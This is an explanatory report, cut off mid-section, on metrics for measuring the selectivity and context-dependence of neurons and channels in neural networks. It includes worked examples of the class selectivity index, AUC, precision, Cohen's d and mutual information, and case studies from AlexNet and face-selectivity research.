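# Measuring selectivity and context-dependence of neurons and channels in neural networks

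## What is being measured: units, responses, selectivity and context

The selectivity of a neuron in an artificial neural network is how much its activity distinguishes one category of input from the rest, for example pictures of dogs from other pictures, or French text from text in other languages. Its context-dependence is how much its activity at a given word or image patch changes with the surrounding text or image. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, rely on both when they write that a neuron "detects" dogs or French. To quantify such a claim, they must decide what to record and what to compare, and different decisions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neuron.

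### Neurons and channels

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. For the input (3, 1), the sum is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the activation is 4. For the input (1, 2), the sum is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

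A convolutional layer, common in image models, applies a small set of weights, called a filter, at every location in the image. The grid of results is a feature map, or channel. For example, moving a filter with the weights −1 and 1 along a row of pixels with the brightness values 0, 0, 5, 5 gives 0, 5, 0. The filter responds only where the row turns from dark to light. A layer usually has many filters, each producing its own channel. For one image, each channel has one activation per grid location.

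Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most are transformers, which alternate attention layers with MLP layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains that attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP processes each token separately. An MLP neuron therefore has one activation per token and no direct access to the neighbouring words. If its activation on "bank" differs between two sentences, attention earlier in the network must have carried the difference to that position. Context means everything in the input other than the token or image patch at which the activation is read.

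Many recent language models use gated neurons, which complicate the picture. Such a neuron has two sets of input weights and computes two weighted sums, $x_{\text{gate}}$ and $x_{\text{in}}$. In the SwiGLU variety, its activation is

$$\text{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}},$$

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out, a strong activation can then have either sign. When the gate is open and $x_{\text{in}}$ is strongly positive, the neuron adds its output vector to the model's running state; when $x_{\text{in}}$ is strongly negative, the neuron subtracts it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a case from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model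 from Meta. One neuron in layer 28 promotes the token "John", both in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and it does so only through negative activations. Anyone who looked only at the inputs with the highest activations would miss this behaviour entirely.

"Channel" is the word most likely to mislead in this field, because papers use it for different things. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) uses it for a hidden neuron of a transformer MLP, with a "reader" that determines when the neuron responds and a "writer" that determines what it adds back. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), a "vocabulary channel" is a direction obtained by rotating the weight vector of a single neuron, and the method extracts up to 50 from each vector.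 "Unit" is a safer word. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses it for a single MLP neuron or a whole feature map, whichever it is measuring.

### Origins in neuroscience

The idea of measuring a cell by what it responds to came from neuroscience. A tuning curve plots a cell's firing rate against one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a line. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported cells in cat visual cortex that responded best to slits of light at a particular orientation. Such a cell's tuning curve peaks at the preferred angle, and a narrower peak means the cell is more selective.

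The extreme case of selectivity is the "grandmother cell", which would fire for one person and nothing else. Jerry Lettvin introduced the term around 1969 in a course at MIT, with a made-up story about a neurosurgeon who cured a patient's obsession with his mother by removing every cell that responded to her. For decades the idea served mostly as a joke or a straw man. In 2005, researchers recording from epilepsy patients found cells that fired for pictures of a particular celebrity, most famously Jennifer Aniston. They did not claim to have found grandmother cells, because they had shown each patient a limited set of pictures and could not rule out that the cell would also fire for another face. The same reservation applies to any network unit tested on a finite set of inputs.

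The study of context-dependence began under the name mixed selectivity. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues coined the term for neurons in the prefrontal cortex that encode a combination of variables during a complex task. Most interest has been in the nonlinear form, which *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines as an interaction in which the response to a combination differs from the sum of the responses to its parts. If a picture alone adds 2 spikes and a task alone adds 3, but the two together add 9, the extra 4 come from the interaction. A grandmother cell that responds only when "female", "actress" and "blonde" are all present is an extreme example. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*,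 Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) found neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity more often in the prefrontal than in the parietal cortex of macaque monkeys.

Machine learning researchers borrowed the idea of selectivity and the formulas for measuring it from neuroscience. For example, Morcos and colleagues based their class selectivity index, now a standard score, on indices from systems neuroscience.

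### Preference, context and use

The statement "this unit detects financial text" can be about any of three things: whether the unit responds more to financial text than to other text, whether its response depends on the context or only on the current token, or whether the rest of the network uses the response.

Suppose a language model has three units. Unit A responds to the word "bank" in any context. Unit B responds to every word of a financial article, including "the". Unit C responds only to "bank" in a financial article. If we compare their responses to "bank" in financial articles with their responses to random words from novels, all three score high, although A's response depends only on the word, B's only on the context, and C's on both. A score for category preference based on this comparison cannot tell them apart, whatever the formula. Distinguishing them requires varying the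 word and the context separately.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) isolates the effect of context by fixing the current token at "the" and its position at the middle of the model's window, so any remaining variation in a neuron's activation must come from the surrounding text. It then estimates how much each word elsewhere in the text would add, through attention, to the input of each neuron in the first MLP layer. The method ranks neurons by the size of these contributions and sets a threshold low enough to keep at least 100. Most of the selected neurons respond to a recognisable high-level property of the surrounding text.

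Measuring a unit's selectivity or context-dependence does not show whether the network uses the unit. A response can be strong, clean and context-dependent even if later layers do not use it. Testing this requires an intervention such as ablation, which means replacing the unit's activation with zero or its average and measuring how much the network's performance drops. Morcos and colleagues found that class selectivity predicted this drop poorly.

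### Choices that come before the statistic

The choice of unit matters even within a single MLP layer. The hidden neurons sit between two weight matrices, and the second matrix, the down-projection, mixes their activations into the layer's output. A researcher could compute a selectivity score for any entry of the hidden activations or of the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the hidden activations are the better choice, because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden neuron separately and so gives those coordinates a special status that the output's coordinates lack. On a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, they needed about 100 times fewer entries to reproduce the model's behaviour when they used the hidden activations instead of the MLP output.

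Measured selectivity also depends on the inputs. Gurnee and colleagues use the example of a neuron that seems to represent politicians. If the dataset contains only names, some of politicians and some of other people, a neuron that responds to all political content (including "The Democratic Party") will look like a politician neuron. If the dataset contains politicians' names and random tokens, a neuron for people in general will look like one too, since few random tokens refer to people. The meaning of a high score therefore depends as much on the negative examples as on the positive ones. A good set of negative examples includes near misses, such as political text that doesn't mention politicians and text about people unconnected to politics.

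Measuring selectivity also requires deciding which inputs belong to the category. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) lists the common sources of labels: an existing labelled dataset, human raters, a model that assigns labels, or a generator that produces inputs from a prompt, which then serves as the label. Each source has its own errors, and a wrong label can make a selective unit look less selective than it is. Labels also differ in whether they apply to a whole input, a pixel or a token. If a researcher decided what a neuron detects by looking at certain inputs, that explanation will look more accurate on those inputs than it should, so Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing it on others.

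A unit can be read before or after its nonlinearity. A ReLU turns sums of −1 and −10 both into 0, so a category that raises the sum from −10 to −1 would change the reading before the ReLU but would not affect any later layer. This is a good reason to read after the nonlinearity, as Gurnee and colleagues do. In gated neurons, Swish applies only to the gate, so "after the nonlinearity" could mean either the Swish output or the full product. The Swish output is mostly positive, whereas the full product can be strongly negative, and some scores, such as the class selectivity index, only make sense when the average responses are not negative.

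Most scores need one number per input, but a channel has one value per location and a language-model neuron has one per token. Pooling reduces these values to one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the two standard forms, which take the maximum or the average of the values in a window. A window that covers the whole map summarises an entire image. The pooled value is the unit's response to that input.

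Suppose that a channel produces these 3×3 maps for two images:

```
Image A        Image B
0  0  0        2  3  2
0  9  0        3  4  3
0  0  0        3  4  3
```

The maximum is 9 for image A and 4 for image B, so the channel's peak response is more than twice as strong for A. The mean is 1 for A and 3 for B, which reverses the order. If A shows a small dog in a field and B shows a close-up of grass, the maximum suggests that the channel responds to dogs, while the mean suggests that it responds to grass. Both measures are valid, but they have different weaknesses. The maximum picks up a strong response anywhere in the input, but it depends on a single location, and a longer text has more positions where a high value could occur. The mean is steadier, but it dilutes responses to anything brief or small.

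Morcos and colleagues average activations over the whole feature map, while Avrahamy and colleagues take the highest activation across the tokens of a text. Both forms of pooling discard the location of the response. Gurnee and colleagues note that averaging activations over French sentences makes a neuron for French nouns and a neuron for French verbs both look like neurons for French. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at activations on individual tokens.

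### Polysemanticity, superposition and learned features

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and monosemantic if it responds to one. A selectivity score that compares one category with the rest is often low for a polysemantic unit, even when the unit responds strongly and reliably to each of its categories.

Superposition is a proposed cause of polysemantic neurons. A network may need to represent more features (recognisable properties of the input) than it has neurons. It can give each feature its own direction in activation space and let the directions overlap. For example, three features fit into two neurons if their directions point to the corners of a triangle, though features interfere somewhat when two occur together. Each neuron then takes part in representing several features. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as *superposition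 is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Two features that lie along the two diagonals of a two-neuron space do not interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the features. An autoencoder of this kind takes a vector of activations $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a much longer vector $\mathbf{f}$, whose $i$-th entry is

$$f_i = g\big(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) + c_i\big).$$

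Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ holds the learned weights for that entry, $\mathbf{b}$ and $c_i$ are learned offsets, and $g$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Training adjusts the weights so that $\mathbf{x}$ can be reconstructed from $\mathbf{f}$ while most entries of $\mathbf{f}$ stay at zero. Each entry is a sparse autoencoder feature. It has one value per input, so researchers can score it as they score a neuron. The reconstruction is never perfect, so a feature's selectivity describes an approximation of the network.

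Researchers disagree about how polysemantic neurons are. For years, the common view was that most neurons in language models were too mixed to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata adds that the figure depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for a related model, but sorts a neuron's responses by their role in the network's computation, so inputs with unrelated meanings can still count as one job. Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron contributes to the output, and found two unrelated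 concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By that standard the "John" neuron is consistent, although the texts that activate it have little in common. These figures measure something different from a selectivity score over input categories, so a neuron can score well on one and badly on the other.

Even if most neurons can be interpreted individually, there may be a great many to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold.

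## Scoring a unit against labelled categories

Researchers can compute a selectivity score from a unit's response to each input and that input's label, but they have no agreed formula. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 18 metrics and 19 earlier studies into one framework. Most scores compare either average responses or how the inputs rank when sorted by response.

A hypothetical unit shows how far these scores can diverge. Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 100 images each. The unit's response is 10 for ten images of class A and 0 for the other 90. In each of the other nine classes, its response is 5 for two images (18 in total) and 0 for the rest. Its ten strongest responses are all to class A, but it does not respond to 90% of the images in that class.

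### Scores that compare averages

The class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues is

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean response to the class with the highest mean and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean response across all other classes. The invented unit has a mean of 1 for class A and 0.1 for the others, so its index is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. An index of 0 means that every class has the same mean, and 1 means that only one class produces any response.

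The index depends only on the ratio of the two means. If the preferred class has $R$ times the mean of the others, the index is $(R-1)/(R+1)$. A ratio of 2 gives 0.33, a ratio of 10 gives 0.82 and a ratio of 19 gives 0.9. A unit can reach a high ratio by responding strongly to one class or by not responding to almost everything else. If we add 1 to every response of the invented unit, the means become 2 and 1.1 and the index falls to 0.29, even though the unit separates the classes as well as before. If the other classes have a negative mean, the index can exceed 1.

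Cohen's d compares the difference in means with the spread of the responses:

$$d = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{s}, \qquad s^2 = w\,s_A^2 + (1-w)\,s_B^2, \qquad w = \frac{n_A-1}{N-2}.$$

Here B is all inputs outside class A, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of inputs in the two groups, $N$ is their total, and $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are the variances of the responses. The weight $w$ gives the larger group more influence on the pooled variance $s^2$. For the invented unit, the variances are about 9.09 for class A and 0.49 for the rest. The pooled variance is 1.34, which gives a d of about 0.78. Adding a constant to every response or multiplying every response by the same positive number doesn't change d.

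Neuroscientists often use a similar measure, d′ ("d-prime"), which usually averages the two variances equally instead of weighting them by the number of inputs. That average is 4.79 for the invented unit, so d′ is only 0.41. The weighted version is higher because 90% of the images are outside class A, and the unit's responses to those images vary little. Anyone who reports "d" for classes of unequal size should therefore state which formula they used.

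Studies of category selectivity also use the t-statistic. *TopoNets* (2025), which builds networks with a brain-like spatial layout, gives it as

$$t = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}.$$

The invented unit has a t of about 3.0. With ten times as many images and the same proportions, t would rise to about 9.5, while d would hardly change. A large t is evidence that a difference exists, but it does not show that the difference is large.

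### Scores that compare rankings

Precision is the share of inputs with activations above some threshold that belong to the category. Zhou and colleagues used it in 2015 to find "object detectors" in image networks. They took the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly, asked people what the images showed, and counted the unit as a detector if more than 75% showed the same kind of object. With labelled data, a researcher can count the labels instead. The invented unit's ten highest responses are all to class A images, so its top-10 precision is 100%. Its precision across all 28 images that produce any response is only 10/28, or 36%, so a precision score is hard to interpret without knowing how many top images were used.

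Recall is the share of the category's inputs that activate the unit above the threshold. For the invented unit it is 10%, whether the threshold lies just above 0 or just above 5. Some papers swap the names "precision" and "recall". Oikarinen and colleagues use "recall" for the share of strongly activating inputs that show the concept, because they treat the concept label as a prediction of the unit's activity. This report uses the more common convention, in which the unit's activity predicts the label.

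An example from the same paper shows why both precision and recall matter. A unit for pets is active for two dogs and a cat, and silent for a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" is too broad for this unit, but its precision is still 100%, since every active image shows an animal. Its recall is only 50%. The label "dog" is too narrow but still has 100% recall, with a precision of 67%. Only "pet" scores 100% on both.

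Localist selectivity is a yes-or-no criterion that Bowers and colleagues used in 2014. A unit passes if it responds more strongly to every input in one category than to any input outside it. Such a unit is the closest counterpart to a grandmother cell. The invented unit fails because 90 images of class A produce no response.

*Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) turned this criterion into a graded score called top-class selectivity. The score is the number of images in a class that produce a higher response than any image outside it, divided by the size of the class. The invented unit scores 10/100, or 10%. A unit is localist exactly when it scores 100%. The same group later renamed the measure "recall with perfect precision". It is fragile because a single image from another class can reduce the score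 to zero if it produces a very high response.

AUC takes every possible pair of one input from the category and one from outside it. If $a$ and $b$ are the two responses, then

$$\text{AUC} = P(a > b) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a = b).$$

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate (the share of other inputs above the threshold) as the threshold moves. An AUC of 0.5 means no preference and 1 means perfect separation. In the invented example, the response to the class A image is 10 in 10% of pairs, and it is always the higher of the two. In another 88.2% of pairs (0.9 × 0.98), both responses are 0, and these ties count as half. The AUC is 0.1 + 0.441, or about 0.54.

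AUC is common in recent work on single neurons. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) used it to score single dimensions of attention heads. In four of five language models, the dimension that ranked highest in causal tests scored at least 0.969, while randomly chosen dimensions scored 0.65 to 0.75. A score of 0.7 may be ordinary for a task, even though it is well above chance (0.5).

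Two other ranking scores are useful when the category is rare or when a claim needs a threshold. Average precision is the average of the precision values as the threshold is lowered step by step, with each step weighted by the recall it adds. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses it to rank MLP neurons in language models by how well their values at the last token of a sentence separate one concept from the others. The invented unit has an average precision of 0.19. A unit with no preference would have 0.10, because class A makes up 10% of the images. Maximum informedness is the largest difference between recall and the false-positive rate (recall minus the rate) across all thresholds. For the invented unit it is 0.10, at a threshold between 5 and 10.

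| Score | Invented unit | No preference | Perfect separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.82 | 0 | depends on the baseline |
| Precision, top 10 | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Top-class selectivity | 10% | near 0% | 100% |
| Cohen's d | 0.78 | 0 | no fixed value |
| Maximum informedness | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Average precision | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.5 | 1 |

The "no preference" column gives ideal values. In a finite sample, chance alone usually pushes the index above 0.

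### Why the scores disagree

The index of 0.82 and the AUC of 0.54 are computed from the same responses. The index depends only on the mean response for class A and the mean for the rest, and ten strong responses are enough to make the first ten times the second. AUC compares images in pairs, and in most pairs the unit is silent for both. The unit's response to an image is therefore usually no help in guessing whether the image belongs to class A.

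Precision is high because it covers only the images at the top of the ranking, where the unit is reliable. Recall is low because most class A images rank lower. The unit rarely responds, but its strongest responses are a good sign of class A.

Cohen's d looks fairly large because the pooled standard deviation is small. Readers often convert d to AUC with the formula $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The formula assumes that both groups of responses are normally distributed with the same standard deviation $s$. A random response from group A minus a random response from group B is then normal with mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$. For the invented unit, the formula gives 0.71, far from the true AUC of 0.54.

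The formula fails for two reasons. First, responses to class A vary much more than responses to the other classes. If we allow for the unequal spreads but still assume normal distributions, the estimate drops to about 0.61. Second, the responses are not normally distributed, since more than 97% of them are exactly 0, and this accounts for the rest of the gap. Units that follow a ReLU often have many zero responses, so researchers should compute AUC directly from the responses.

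A small change to the invented unit affects the scores very differently. If the 18 weaker responses rise from 5 to 11, top-10 precision for class A and top-class selectivity both drop from 100% to 0%. The index falls only to 0.64, and the AUC stays at 0.54.

In other cases the index is misleading. A unit that gives 11 to every image of class A and 10 to every other image separates the class perfectly, so it is localist and has an AUC of 1, but its index is only 1/21, or about 0.05. Conversely, a unit that responds to only one image in the dataset has an index of 1 for that image's class, but its AUC is 0.505 if the class has 100 images. Gale and colleagues constructed similar examples in 2019 to argue that the index does not measure selectivity for a whole class.

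### The comparison on AlexNet

Real units can be just as misleading. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared these measures on AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They analysed 233 channels from the last convolutional layer and 4,977 neurons from the two fully connected layers after it, fc6 and fc7.

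No hidden unit in AlexNet was localist, although many seemed highly selective by some measures. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons had a class selectivity index above 0.9, and 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 images. The highest top-class selectivity in the hidden layers was 8%, for an fc7 neuron that preferred Monarch butterflies. The same neuron had a class selectivity index of 0.90 and a precision of 97%.

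Gale and colleagues examined another Monarch neuron, in fc6. Monarchs made up 59 of the 60 images that activated it most, and its index was 0.92. It met the 75% criterion of Zhou and colleagues for a Monarch detector. But the dataset contained 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs, so a threshold that admitted only the top 60 images would miss 95% of them. Monarchs were spread across the neuron's whole range of responses, and 72 of them produced no response.

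The neuron's high index had a different cause from its high precision. Its response was exactly 0 for 596,734 images, more than 80% of the total, which kept the average for the other classes very low. Many neurons in fc6 and fc7 had a high index for several classes at once, so a high index does not mean that a unit prefers one class alone. In the 2019 study, the average index in fc7 was 0.85 for the class with the highest mean and 0.83 for the class with the second highest. One fc7 neuron scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common class among its top images was orangutans, at 14%.

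The measures also ranked the units differently. Across units, the index had a correlation of 0.38 with precision and only 0.14 with maximum informedness. The fc7 neuron with the highest index had a score of 0.94 but a precision of 11% among its top 100 images. Switching scores would therefore change which units a researcher picks for study and how selective they appear.

Gale and colleagues concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They make a strong case against using precision and the index as evidence for detectors, but two of the figures behind their wider conclusion need context.

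For the neuron with the highest informedness, 0.91 for Monarchs, the reported share of false alarms is over 99%, meaning that over 99% of the images above its best threshold showed something else. The share is this high largely because Monarchs are rare in the dataset. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of the other images exceed the threshold, but that is still roughly 65,000 of about 720,000 images, compared with at most 1,241 Monarchs. These numbers put the share of false alarms at no more than about 98%, slightly below the reported figure. If Monarchs were half of the images, at least 91% of those above the same threshold would be Monarchs. An informedness of 0.91 also guarantees an AUC of at least 0.91, so the neuron separates Monarchs from other images well, but its response is weak evidence of a Monarch when Monarchs are so rare.

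The other figure is the top-class selectivity of 8%. Rejecting a hidden unit as a detector because of that score would also mean rejecting a unit that the network was trained to use as one. The 2019 study also measured AlexNet's output layer, where each unit stands for one class by design. The goldfinch unit, one of the best in that layer, scored only 8.4% before the softmax, the final step that turns the outputs into probabilities. Almost all goldfinches activated it more than most other images did, but a few other images ranked high enough to lower the score. After the softmax, in which a high output for one class lowers the probability of every other class, the score rose to 95.2%.

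Gale and colleagues also checked units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in two later networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Network Dissection measures the overlap between the areas where a channel is active and hand-drawn outlines of objects, then divides it by the total area that either covers. A channel counts as a detector if this ratio is above 0.04. The top bus channel in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet had an average response of 72.5 to buses and 22.8 to other images, yet none of its top 100 images was a bus. It was active for 99% of the bus images, but also for 82% of the others. This channel is almost the reverse of the invented unit, because it responds to nearly every bus but responds most strongly to something else.

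*Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis by Martin (2021), reached a similar conclusion with smaller networks. None of the four measures Martin compared covered the full range of selectivity. Each gave nearly the same score, either very low or very high, to units that differed considerably. Two, the index and precision, gave inflated scores to units that respond rarely. Martin recommended maximum informedness as the most reliable of the four.

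### Agreement between face-selectivity metrics

The AlexNet work compared measures from different research traditions, so some disagreement was to be expected. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, found that even standard neuroscience measures disagree about a single category, faces. They studied a VGG-16 network trained to recognise faces and objects, and showed it pictures that neuroscientists use to locate category-selective brain areas.

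They compared four criteria for calling a unit face-selective:

- a face selectivity index above 0.3, which they describe as a response at least twice as strong to faces as to other pictures;
- a d′ above 0.65;
- a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares ranks instead of averages, with p below 0.001;
- a series of t-tests against each non-face category, all of which had to be significant after correction for multiple testing.

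When locations in a channel were scored separately, the index marked up to 20% of these individual neurons as face-selective, while no other criterion marked more than 3%. When each channel was pooled into one number, d′ marked the most, up to 35% of channels, possibly because pooling smooths out variation between locations. This reduces the spread in the denominator of d′, while the ratio of average responses may hardly change. A statement such as "20% of the units are face-selective" therefore means little without the metric, its threshold and the pooling method.

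Different thresholds could produce different counts even if the metrics ranked the units identically, so Lado and Dobs also compared the rankings. In the last convolutional layer, d′ and the two significance tests ranked the channels similarly, while the index gave a different order. None of the metrics agreed well with a ranking based on how much ablating each channel harmed the network. The index came closest, with an absolute correlation of 0.29.

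Lado and Dobs then tested how much information about faces the selected channels carried. For each metric, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish 100 people using the responses of 96 channels. Accuracy was about the same for every metric, which they take to mean that all the metrics capture comparable information. The information could also be spread so widely that many different sets of 96 channels would do equally well, in which case the test provides little evidence about which metric is better.

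Lado and Dobs also compared a trained network with the same network before training, when its weights were random. From the middle layers onward, the metrics agreed more in the trained network than in the untrained one. Agreement increased with depth only in the trained network. Several earlier studies have reported category-selective units in untrained networks. Such findings depend more on the choice of metric than the same findings in trained networks, so they need confirmation with more than one metric.

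### Units that prefer several classes, or none

The scores so far all compare one category with everything else, so they can miss polysemantic units. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit of their index, which would give a low score to a unit with a little information about every class.

Mutual information captures what the index misses. It measures how much a unit's response reduces uncertainty about the class:

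$$I = H(\text{class}) - H(\text{class} \mid \text{response}),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Take ten equally common classes and two units without noise. One unit responds with 1 to a single class and 0 to the other nine. Its index is 1, and its response carries 0.47 bits, because the answer is usually "not that class". The other unit responds with 1 to five classes and 0 to the remaining five. Its index is only 0.38, but it carries a full bit. The index and mutual information put these two units in opposite orders.

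The class selectivity index and mutual information can also disagree in real networks. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on small photographs with and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training. Batch normalisation lowered the channels' class selectivity index but raised their mutual information. Together, these results suggest that batch normalisation spreads each channel's information over more classes. The index alone would suggest that it makes channels less informative about class.

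*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) uses mutual information to build a score that shows whether a unit prefers a class, and which one. Mutual information alone does not show this. A neuron's surprisal for a concept is the negative logarithm of the fraction of neurons that have at least as much mutual information with that concept as it does. Its selectivity for the concept is that surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts.

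For example, a neuron in the top 1% for one concept and exactly at the median for nine others has a selectivity of 0.42. With only one other concept, the same neuron would score 0.87. Scores from concept lists of different lengths are therefore not comparable, as Knauer and Rodner warn. They applied the method to medical data in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, and found no selectivity above 0.73. The neuron that ranked first in the whole network for transport accidents had a selectivity of only 0.30, because it was also informative about other diagnoses.

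A unit can also be scored by how many classes it responds to. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) take the $N$ images that activate a unit most and find $M$, the smallest number of classes that accounts for a set share of the activation. Their score is $(N-M)/(N-1)$. They also call it a class selectivity index, but it has little in common with that of Morcos and colleagues. If 100 top images come equally from two classes, the score is 0.99, and the method lists both classes. Like precision, the score covers only the top images. Rafegas and colleagues keep only images that reach at least 70% of the unit's maximum, so the invented unit would score a perfect 1.

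Some units have more structure than any of these summaries can convey. Martin describes a unit from a network trained on logic problems whose responses fell into four separate bands, three of which each matched a different logical connective, such as "or" or "if … then". A one-against-the-rest score would describe the top band and treat everything below it as a single group. A plot of the individual responses, coloured by class, shows such bands and would also have shown the Monarchs with zero response in AlexNet.

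A unit can also signal a category by not responding to it. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) calls such units "selectively off" and suggests that they are less likely in brains, where firing uses energy. If a unit responds with 1 to nine classes and 0 to the tenth, its class selectivity index is only 0.06. Its AUC for the tenth class is 0, which is as informative as 1 once we reverse the direction. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models trained on proteins, uses 1 minus the AUC when most of a neuron's activations on a concept are negative. A ReLU unit's activations are never negative, so a researcher would have to look for AUC values well below 0.5 instead.

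### Matching the statistic to the claim

Since each score answers a different question, the choice should follow from the sentence that the researcher wants to write.

| Claim about the unit | Suitable statistic | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| "Its strongest responses are to A" | Precision among the top inputs | Number of top inputs; how common A is |
| "It responds to most of A and to little else" | Recall and false-positive rate | The threshold |
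| "It tends to respond more to A than to other inputs" | AUC | AUC of other units in the network |
| "When it is active, the input is probably A" | Precision at a threshold, or average precision | How common A is |
| "Its average response to A is many times larger" | Class selectivity index | Share of zero responses; index for the runner-up |
| "The difference is large compared with the spread" | Cohen's d | Which formula for the spread |
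| "It separates A from everything else without error" | Localist selectivity | Number of inputs tested |
| "It carries information about the class" | Mutual information | Which classes the response distinguishes |

"Detects" is the hardest claim to match because it implies several of these at once. Gale and colleagues suggest a reasonable standard: at some threshold, the unit should respond to more than half of the category's inputs, and more than half of its responses should be to that category. The invented unit fails the first requirement because it responds to only 10% of class A. The best Monarch neuron in AlexNet easily meets the first requirement but, at its best threshold, fails the second on ImageNet, where Monarchs are rare. It would pass on a dataset with equal numbers of Monarchs and other images. Anyone claiming that a unit detects something therefore has to state how common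 the category is in the data, and also has to fix the threshold in advance. Martin notes that one research group used cutoffs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on the same scale to define a "localist" unit in three studies, so its counts of such units can't be compared.

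## Scoring a unit without labels, from the inputs that activate it most

All the scores in the previous section need a labelled category. Often nobody knows which category to try, and a large network has too many units to guess one for each. Researchers can instead collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, use a second model to measure how similar those inputs are, and take high similarity as a sign that the unit responds to one thing.

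### Measuring how alike the top inputs are

The researcher ranks a dataset's inputs by the unit's response and keeps the top ones, usually between 5 and 50. For images, these can be whole pictures or only the patches where the unit was active. An embedding model then turns each input into a vector, with similar inputs getting vectors that point in similar directions. Popular choices are CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. The researcher then compares the vectors, typically by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

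*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes two scores of this kind. The first, Clarity, compares every pair of top inputs. Written as an average over $n$ inputs with embeddings $\mathbf{z}_1, \dots, \mathbf{z}_n$, it is

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{z}_j).$$

The other score, Polysemanticity, sorts the inputs into clusters and then compares the clusters. With two clusters whose average embeddings are $\mathbf{c}_1$ and $\mathbf{c}_2$, a simple version is

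$$\text{Polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{c}_1, \mathbf{c}_2).$$

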